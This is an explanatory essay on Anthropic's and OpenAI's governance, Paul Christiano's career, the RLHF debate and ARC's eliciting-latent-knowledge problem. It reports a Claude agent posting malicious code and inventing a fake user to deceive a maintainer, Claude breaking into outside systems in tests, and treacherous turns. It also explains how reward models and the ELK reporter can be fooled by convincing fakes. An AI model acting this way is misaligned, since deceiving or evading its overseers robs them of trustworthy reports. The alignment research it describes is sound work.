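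By October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the members as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a foreign-policy expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Unlike Christiano, none of them is known for AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

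The trust's majority on the board did not last long. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats if loops is right about who appointed whom. Jay Kreps, another director the trust had appointed, resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not filled his seat. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, including both Amodeis. Under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could therefore have decided a vote that split the board along those lines for more than four months. No such vote is publicly known, and the trustees could have ended this arrangement at any time by filling the seat.

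A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic called a "failsafe." The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that compared the two companies and found Anthropic's structure better, but pointed out that Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust altogether.

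Anthropic has always called the trust an experiment, and a failsafe is reasonable in an experiment. But the trust is meant to protect safety from investor pressure when safety and profit conflict, and this provision makes it weakest when investors agree with each other. How weak depends on the exact thresholds, which are presumably in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement as of early October 2026, so outsiders could not check its arrangements by reading the contract, as Amodei did when he caught Altman out over the Microsoft deal.

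### A promise to pause, and its withdrawal

The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023, addressed a concern Amodei had raised in 2020, when he asked for his safety team to have a veto over releases. The policy set a rule in advance instead of giving one group a veto. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards at each level. If Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. ARC had helped to develop the idea of such policies.

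A public rule is better than a private veto because outsiders can see when a company breaks the rule. But Anthropic still judged for itself how dangerous its models were, and it could rewrite the rule.

In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance that the risks were under control. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy, included this in a list of complaints about the company that October. He also objected to a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that the company had written, which has no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei publicly defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

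Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause as rivals drew close and pausing became expensive, the only conditions in which such a commitment matters. There is a serious argument for withdrawing it. If Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would carry on, and the most advanced models would then belong to companies it considers less careful. But Anthropic knew this when it made the promise in 2023.

OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause is a close parallel. It too was a public promise that would be hard to keep in a race, and by Amodei's account a deal with an investor undermined it. But Anthropic changed its policy openly, whereas Amodei accused Altman of denying what was in the contract. That difference matters a great deal to someone who objected mainly to dishonesty, but much less to someone who objected to the loss of the safeguard.

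In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher wrote publicly that AI might wipe out humanity within a decade, Amodei published an essay in favour of "pacing", a slowdown across the whole industry. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock market registration statement to mean that the company will not slow down alone. It will admit outside evaluators, but wants the other measures to apply to everyone.

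Shortly after the listing in November, Amodei went further. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) quotes a statement in which he promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models to be confident that they were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." If he meant that Anthropic would wait while its rivals went ahead, he was restoring much of what the company had dropped in February, but he gave no threshold that outsiders could use to hold him to it.

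### From 50 people to 5,000

The founders first planned a research laboratory of about 50 people with few products. That fits their public statements in 2021 and Amodei's farewell memo, in which the market made up only a quarter of his ideal company. By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

The founders' reasoning had changed well before the company grew that large. Morley and colleagues explained in October 2023 that Anthropic, which had released Claude to the public that March, thought it could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The 2021 announcement had already made the first half of this argument, that safety research needed large models and large models needed money. Once the money had to come from customers, the company also needed good products.

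Mowshowitz puts the money Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion, its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue was growing by 45 percent a quarter, so Anthropic expects to earn that amount sooner, but it needs the growth to continue. A long pause would therefore be far harder for Anthropic than for a laboratory of 50 people, whatever Anthropic's policy required.

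Amazon, Google and Anthropic's other strategic partners hold mainly Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. Anthropic seems to have learned from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI to avoid giving its largest partners a vote. But Microsoft got its power to block mergers through a contract, so Amazon or Google could have a similar power without votes.

### The founders' controlling vote

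On 1 June 2026, Anthropic sent the US securities regulator a confidential draft of its plans for a stock-market listing (Anthropic, 2026). The public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Trading began on 19 November, and Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day.

The registration statement divides the company's stock into five classes:

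| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
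| N | Mainly strategic partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The Class F share is new. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would get extra voting power for the first time. The share is held by a company whose only members are the seven founders who resigned together in December 2020, and any four of them can decide how its votes are cast. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that Benjamin Mann, who also came from OpenAI and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

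Together, the trust and the founders can therefore elect every director. The trust picks the majority, who could in principle replace Amodei as chief executive. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the filing cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so its main power is choosing directors.

The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. After that, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to take over the board. The trust's special share does not expire. Even if it passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

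However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders, while they remain, to overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the company's leaders and staff now largely control the failsafe. This protects the trust from investors who want faster profits, but much less from founders who have persuaded their employees. OpenAI's staff showed how powerful leaders and employees can be together in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed.

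The trust even helped the founders gain some influence. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

Anthropic defends the founders' vote by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors have pushed many companies towards short-term profit, and the vote makes that harder at Anthropic. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake and can do so without losing the vote, which weakens the suspicion that they want control to get richer. But at OpenAI, Amodei had worried about a leader as well as investors. The founders' vote does not restrain Anthropic's own leaders, and it gives them a formal power that Altman did not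 have in 2020.

### Critics inside and outside

As the listing approached, some prominent people in AI safety who had sympathised with Anthropic openly broke with it, and Nolan reports that they now see the company as a threat. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build more powerful ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety, was among them.

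Anthropic does intend to do what the protesters were objecting to. In Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His account is secondhand, but it describes a group that used to consider Anthropic an ally.

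Current employees have complained too. According to Wright's summary of an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic feared that their unreleased models were becoming too powerful to release safely. They also suspected that their leaders cared too much about winning. Amodei's circle had made much the same complaint about OpenAI in 2020. If employees at both companies now make it, competition is probably as much the cause as any one chief executive's character, and replacing Altman would not have been enough to solve the problem.

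Calvin also complains about Anthropic's candour, a quality Amodei had found lacking in Altman. After Claude broke into outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim. Calvin also objected to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei took responsibility and agreed that Anthropic could have handled both matters better, but denied that a few mistakes undermined its record.

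He replied mainly with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. Over the past year, he said, it had supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, and had added strong protections against biological weapons to its models. Mowshowitz summarises others, including delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He accepts that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make them in several cases. The list is a good answer to anyone who thinks the company's concern for safety is only marketing, but it is less useful against critics like Coxon, who think Anthropic should not be building such models at all.

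### Did the split speed up the race?

A more basic criticism is that the people who left OpenAI made the AI race worse by starting a rival. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by suggesting that generative AI might not have boomed so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

The main evidence is the release of ChatGPT. Hao has reported that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release it in November 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. The timing mattered because other companies were waiting for proof that such products could succeed. According to Hao, Google's head of research argued after GPT-3 that the company should combine its efforts in one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them.

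Anthropic can answer that it was keeping the first Claude off the market at the time, and it did sacrifice a chance to release the first hugely popular chatbot. But news of Claude was apparently enough to make OpenAI move faster. Amodei had also favoured building GPT-3 quickly and releasing it slowly. One weakness of that plan is that competitors respond to what they think a laboratory has, even if it hasn't been released.

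It is hard to say how much time the rumour saved. OpenAI already had the language model and years of work on human feedback, so it would probably have released a chatbot before long. The founders may have done more to speed up the race while they were at OpenAI, by building GPT-3 and publishing the scaling laws, which let every competitor estimate what it would get for its money. They would presumably have continued that work if they had stayed. Their departure may even have delayed OpenAI for a while, since its staff had to ask who would train GPT-4. In the longer run, though, the split created a second company with the money and skill to build the largest models, and each has had to keep up with the other.

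Amodei's reply is that Anthropic has started a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the front sets a standard that others have to meet. He told Calvin that this works far better if the company is among the leaders. There is some evidence that rivals do follow, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar policies within a year of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But if rivals copied Anthropic when it promised to pause, they may also feel freer to drop their own promises now that it has dropped this one.

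### Reading 2020 from 2026

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is poor evidence of what its founders wanted all along. Founders who had never cared about safety would have dropped the promise, but so might founders who cared a great deal and came to believe that pausing while others continued would do harm. Six years of competition and hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments can also change what people are willing to do.

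The founders' controlling vote is slightly more informative. Amodei had fought for control at OpenAI, over the language project as well as safety, and the vote fits that pattern. But he and the other founders went more than five years without extra votes, though they may not have needed them while the company was private. They also created a trust whose directors could dismiss him, which founders interested only in power would have had little reason to do.

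The founders' conduct in the first two years is better evidence of their motives, because they had less to lose and their memories of OpenAI were fresh. The committee they planned in 2021 suggests that they cared about governance, and their decision to withhold Claude in 2022 suggests that they meant what they had said about slow releases. Neither shows how much these concerns mattered compared with their distrust of Altman. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman played a part. This agrees with the other accounts, although the former employees may be repeating what they heard at Anthropic.

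The 2026 structure fits the view that the founders' complaint was largely about people. They have given the deciding vote to seven named people, and it lapses as they leave instead of passing to successors. All seven are still at Anthropic almost six years after they resigned together. They evidently trust one another, but the public stockholders can't outvote them and have to rely on their judgement.

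## Paul Christiano's departure and his reasons

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021, a few weeks after Amodei's group, but did not join them at Anthropic. He had been running the language model alignment team. In April he announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he planned to work on theory and hire about two researchers in the first year.

Christiano publicly explained his departure within four months, while Anthropic's founders took years to say much about theirs. When he gave his reasons, he was probably under a legal restriction that he did not mention.

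### His answer in 2021

Christiano discussed his departure in an AMA ("ask me anything") that he held on 30 April and 1 May 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. When asked whether there was a particular reason why several people had left OpenAI at about the same time, he attributed his own departure largely to his "desire to work on more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment". He had generally expected to return to such work, and he thought OpenAI was not the best place for it, for "a variety of reasons" that he did not list. He said he would probably have moved sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing the team.

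Irving left in 2019, so if Christiano remembered correctly in his remark about him, Christiano already wanted to do theory before the last quarrels of 2020. That would fit his background, since he trained as a theorist and took up machine learning only in graduate school. More computing power would not have kept him at OpenAI, because the work he wanted to do needed hardly any.

Christiano was reluctant to speak for the others who had left, but he said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he went when they did. First, many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone, so he gained less by staying and more by being free to talk to people outside. Second, their departures had led to "safety-relevant shakeups" at the company, and it felt like an unusually good time to change the management of his team. He admitted that this second reason might be a rationalisation.

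The other departures help explain when Christiano left, even if they were not why he wanted to do theory. He did not say what the shake-ups were or whether he approved of them.

The same person asked whether people interested in alignment should still apply to OpenAI, and Christiano tentatively said yes. He thought there was a reasonable chance that humanity would fail at alignment because people did a poor job under pressure, not because the problem was extremely hard. He saw the best remedy as strong teams applying the best known methods to the newest models. If the problem needed big new ideas, the same teams would have to test and adopt them. He had stayed at OpenAI so long largely to start such an effort, which was continuing under Jan Leike.

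He also suggested DeepMind, Google and ARC, and suspected more groups would soon do good applied work. He did not mention Anthropic, which announced itself four weeks later.

This advice is hard to reconcile with a belief that OpenAI's leaders were too dishonest to be trusted with AGI. If Christiano had believed this, he could have declined to answer, or told people to go elsewhere without giving a reason. But he might have thought that a badly led company needed good alignment researchers more than a well-led one did.

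### Looking for a method with no way to fail

A few weeks earlier, Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) had described the theoretical work he had in mind. He thanked Jared Kaplan, by then at Anthropic, for comments on a draft.

He starts with a proposed way of training an AI system and tries to tell a story in which it leads to "egregious misalignment", which roughly means that the system deliberately works against the people who built it. He keeps adding detail, and if the details contradict each other, he backs up and tries a different story. If he becomes fairly convinced that the story could happen, even if it is unlikely, he looks for a new method, or a new assumption that would rule the story out, and begins again.

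Christiano had two reasons for setting such a strict test. Nobody knew what advanced AI would look like or how quickly it would arrive, and a method that survived every failure story he could think of would have a good chance of working anyway. The test also let him work on paper with simple or extreme cases, without waiting for dangerous systems to exist. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. If the search failed, he expected to find some simple situations in which misalignment seemed inevitable, which would be worth knowing. In the question session he said most people around him were less hopeful but still glad to see him try.

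Human feedback is the essay's first example of a method that fails. In the example, a system predicts what a set of cameras will record if it takes various actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a reward model trained on their ratings picks the system's actions. If the system understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that gives it power in a way they wouldn't notice, while everything on camera looks excellent. The raters would score that plan highly, and so would the reward model.

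The 2017 robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object was a harmless case of the same thing. ARC's first major problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), grew out of the camera example.

Christiano still thought RLHF was worth building, even though it failed his test. In the question session, he said that making it practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it was one of the two pieces of work he was proudest of. When he was asked, in effect, what laboratories would use if AI suddenly became dangerous, he said he expected them to want something like RLHF with the best evaluations they could find.

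Some readers thought the test asked for too much. In a discussion of whether an engineer should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, one critic objected that nobody could yet sketch a bridge that would stand up at all. Christiano replied that he was relying on a more basic intuition that if a program he had written was now searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he must have made an avoidable mistake. The critic's point about the state of the field is fair, but the lack of a design that works even on paper is also a reason to do theory.

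### Did the RLHF research do more harm than good?

By January 2023 ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, and some people who worried about AI thought Christiano had helped to speed up the development of the dangerous AI he feared. He had considered this possibility in the question session, when somebody asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and to say what had happened. He gave five answers, roughly in order of plausibility. The last was that his alignment techniques had hastened the arrival of dangerous AI, either because powerful systems needed them or because they made such systems more profitable.

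Christiano defended the RLHF work of 2017 to 2020 in a post on the Alignment Forum. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it on those judgements. He expected this approach to run into serious problems, because people may be unable to judge the consequences, and a system may behave well until it is strong enough to resist correction, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn.

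Before 2017, however, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to were not interested in these deeper problems, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. Christiano wanted to remove this objection. He first thought of using feedback generated by a program to show that a practical amount would be enough. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using human feedback from the start would be more convincing.

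He also argued that debate and similar proposals use the same components as RLHF, especially a reward model trained on costly judgements. He thought researchers could learn more about how the method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that a field that avoided everything useful would have no engineers who knew how to implement an alignment method.

Christiano's first reply to the charge of speeding up AI was that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed RLHF once it was worth money. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years. Three tenths of a percent of four years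 is about four days, consistent with his guess of "a few days".

He also doubted that delaying AI in this way would be worth much. He compared it to opposing a simpler tax code so that people would hate taxes more. He thought that if models seemed less capable than they were, the public would underestimate them for longer, and investment would then rise more suddenly from a lower base. He preferred that the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had models close to the dangerous kind.

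This argument is weaker than the first because it depends on people using the earlier warning well, and Christiano had come out of the pandemic with a lower opinion of how society handles new problems.

#### The argument with Oliver Habryka

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, responded most sharply. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so he was baffled that Christiano could call it unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as another $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also found it suspicious that the only other lab with a comparable RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

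Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was easy to use, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He argued that OpenAI could have been about as successful by training on good example conversations. He was also sure that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unimpressed by this example, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if Christiano had argued that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

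The disagreement shrank when the two tried to put numbers on it. Habryka said he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total AI investment in 2023, and Christiano said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to that. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI. Both estimates are for the whole release. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so by his numbers RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

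In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened its users, which gave the two something like a test case. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behavior as evidence that imitation could not replace RLHF for a company with a reputation to lose. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

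Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments give Habryka some support, though they compared training on human feedback only with imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries. Christiano's claim that others would have developed the method is stronger, because he and his colleagues had published it in detail and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to continue.

Another commenter worried more about safety than speed. They argued that a model trained only to predict text stays close to the world its text describes, and that RLHF pulls it away in ways nobody fully understands, perhaps towards behaving more like an agent with goals. Christiano answered that training on human-written examples also produced most of the odd effects people blamed on RLHF. He thought the difference in risk was probably small and that only experiments could settle the question.

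Christiano made two concessions in the comments that are more damaging than anything in the post. The first was that much of the research meant to follow RLHF, such as debate, did not work well even on models as large as GPT-3. He had expected it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed, so safety researchers could perhaps have left RLHF to somebody else and done other work in the meantime. The second was that the best case against people like him concerned their part in training large language models, not RLHF. That criticism applies to him, but much more to Amodei, Brown and Kaplan, who built GPT-3.

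### What he left out

Christiano does not appear in accounts of the quarrels over Altman and Brockman, and when he explained why he left, he did not complain about the Microsoft deal, the GPT-3 product or the board. But he was not free to complain, so this is not good evidence that governance had nothing to do with his departure.

In September 2026, a reader of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on LessWrong asked whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left. Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement and had never addressed it publicly. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, saw the agreement in 2024. It barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed, and those who broke it or refused to sign could lose their vested shares. Christiano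 disputed one reader's legal and practical reading of the terms. He held no OpenAI shares by the time he entered government.

He had probably signed before the question session in 2021. If so, his silence then about OpenAI's leaders is very weak evidence. His praise is stronger evidence, because the terms Piper described did not require former staff to recommend the company.

Christiano's choice of work after OpenAI is the clearest evidence of his reasons for leaving. He gave up experiments on large models to do the theory he had said he wanted to do. If he had left mainly because OpenAI had the wrong rules or leaders, and had still wanted to run such experiments, he could have gone to Anthropic with colleagues he knew well. He did care about governance, since in 2023 he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but he took that post two years after leaving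 OpenAI, so it tells us little about why he left. The "variety of reasons" he did not list may have included some distrust, or only the difficulty of doing pencil-and-paper work in a company organised around training large models.

### From government to OpenAI's board

Christiano gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust in April 2024 and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The exit agreements became public a few weeks later. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) counts more than 500 people who may have signed one, and names Christiano among several who later evaluated AI or worked on policy. The concern was that the public could not rely on an official who might be forbidden to criticise a company whose models he assessed. He could have eased that concern by disclosing the agreement once OpenAI began releasing people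 from it.

Christiano stayed on under the next administration, which renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, he returned to OpenAI as a member of its nonprofit board.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, says he is a full member of its own board and its Safety and Security Committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also remains a senior technical adviser to the government, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

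Commenters on his statement quoted an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that gives the committee formal power to require safety measures and to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation's board can also replace the company's directors. One commenter pointed out that much of the danger comes from training models and using them inside the company before any release, and another doubted that OpenAI would follow its own rules.

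Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He was joining the board because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

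Some of Christiano's old allies were dismayed. One commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre where Christiano's ideas are influential. The commenter wrote that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with low integrity. In a 2021 list of ways his work might do harm, Christiano had put giving "social cover for irresponsible projects" third, ahead of speeding up AI. Other commenters thought it useful for some thoughtful people to work inside powerful institutions while others stayed outside and spoke freely.

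Christiano's return does not prove that he never had a quarrel with OpenAI's leaders. Altman sits on the same board, and Christiano is unlikely to have joined it if he thought oversight there was hopeless. But he came back to supervise the company, not to work for its chief executive, and someone who distrusted Altman might want that job more than someone who trusted him. OpenAI had also changed its structure and most of its board since 2021. His advice to young researchers that spring is better evidence of what he thought when he left.

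His view of the danger has changed much more than his account of leaving. In 2021 his median guess for when AI would make the world economy double in four years was 2065. That December he told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the risk of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe.

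Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and that even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026).

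*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Hinton called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because training rewards a system for scoring well rather than for wanting to help. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that had posted malicious code during a British government test, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable. He had expected RLHF to fail in roughly this way since before he built it.

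A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover within a year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. Headlines reported this as "about 10%", which may overstate it, since his September figure of 4 percent is also closer to 10 than to 1 as a ratio. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slowed down. He wanted the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they could keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." He was speaking to Patel as a private citizen. The agreement with California states that his committee can halt a release, but the passage that commenters quoted does not mention stopping research.

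## The Alignment Research Center's work

In December 2021, eight months after Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), it published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first large result of the theoretical work he had left OpenAI to do. The paper describes the problem of making an AI system report what it knows, even where no human judge could catch a false answer. This problem, ELK for short, set the direction of ARC's theoretical research for years. A second team at ARC, which started in 2022, tested whether new language models were dangerous and later became a separate organisation, METR.

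### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues turned the camera example from his earlier essay into a story about a vault with a diamond in it. An AI system runs the vault's locks and traps, and a camera films the room. The central part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a possible plan, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. As in the essay, the system picks plans whose forecast videos people would rate highly.

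Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that stops a thief might produce a video that looks identical to one from a plan that lets the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. But the predictor could hardly forecast the second video correctly unless its calculations took account of the picture. That information is the "latent knowledge" in the problem's name.

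The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Researchers would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope that it also gave true answers in hard cases.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's calculations and puts them into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into "inside the vault" or "out of the country". A human simulator uses only the footage and the plan to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

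Suppose the reporter has to say whether the diamond is still there in these five scenes:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A trapdoor catches the thief | The diamond, and a thief falling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photo over the lens | A crooked photo with tape at the edges | No | No | No |
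| A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect recording | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

People can check the first four scenes, and both reporters get all four right. They disagree only on the fifth, which cannot go into the training data because the people labelling it would give the wrong answer. Training changes a network in response to its errors, and neither reporter makes any on the first four scenes, so training would not change either of them.

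Mistakes by the labelers make the problem worse. If they answered 100 training questions and got one wrong, the human simulator would copy the mistake and score 100, while the direct translator would score 99. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, because the problem remains even then.

Asking the system whether it is honest does not help either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical language model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe. When asked whether it is now completely honest, the model answers yes because that is the answer the questioner is most likely to believe.

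### What this means for human feedback

The reward model in RLHF is close to a human simulator by design, so it gives a convincing fake the same score as a real success. If the fake is easier to produce, training will favour it. Collecting more comparisons would only teach the reward model to predict people's mistakes more accurately.

In 2017 the researchers faced a small case of this problem, the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, and dealt with it by adding visual cues for depth. The equivalent for the vault would be to install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this was sensible but not enough, because it might fail against a system with sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also disliked the idea of people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

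They also argue that debate and amplification, the methods Christiano had helped to propose at OpenAI, would not fully solve the problem. Even if these methods work perfectly, and AI assistants honestly explain to the human judges everything they can discover, the predictor may still know more than the judges. It learned by adjusting its parameters to fit a huge amount of data, and that may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than finding explanations people can follow. They expect, for example, that a future system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could take far more computing power to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. A company that waited for the system that can explain would fall behind its competitors, so ARC wanted a solution that needed only a little more computing power than training the dangerous system.

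This argument explains better than anything else ARC published why Christiano would leave a team that was improving human feedback, because it describes a case that the team's methods would not cover even if everything went well. That case may never arise. Christiano and colleagues accept that ELK may be easy in practice, because the most natural way for a network to answer questions may be to translate what it has already computed.

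### A fix, and the thief who decides late

Much of the ELK report is written as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where it would fail. One of the builder's better ideas uses the order in which the predictor does its calculations.

The predictor computes the video last. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established that the thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator has to wait for the video, because its answers depend on what people will see. So the builder suggests penalising a reporter for the amount of the predictor's work it relies on. If the predictor needs 100 steps and has established the theft by step 40, the penalty is 40 for the direct translator and 100 for the human simulator, so training should produce the translator.

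The breaker replies with the example of a cautious thief, who first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Say the predictor has worked out the tampering by step 20, and the theft by step 40 as before. At step 20 it is still unclear whether the diamond will be safe, but already clear that people will believe it is. A reporter could therefore answer "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. In the training scenes, where people are always right, this shortcut gives the correct answer, sometimes sooner. The penalty now favours the dishonest reporter, at 20 against 40 for the honest one.

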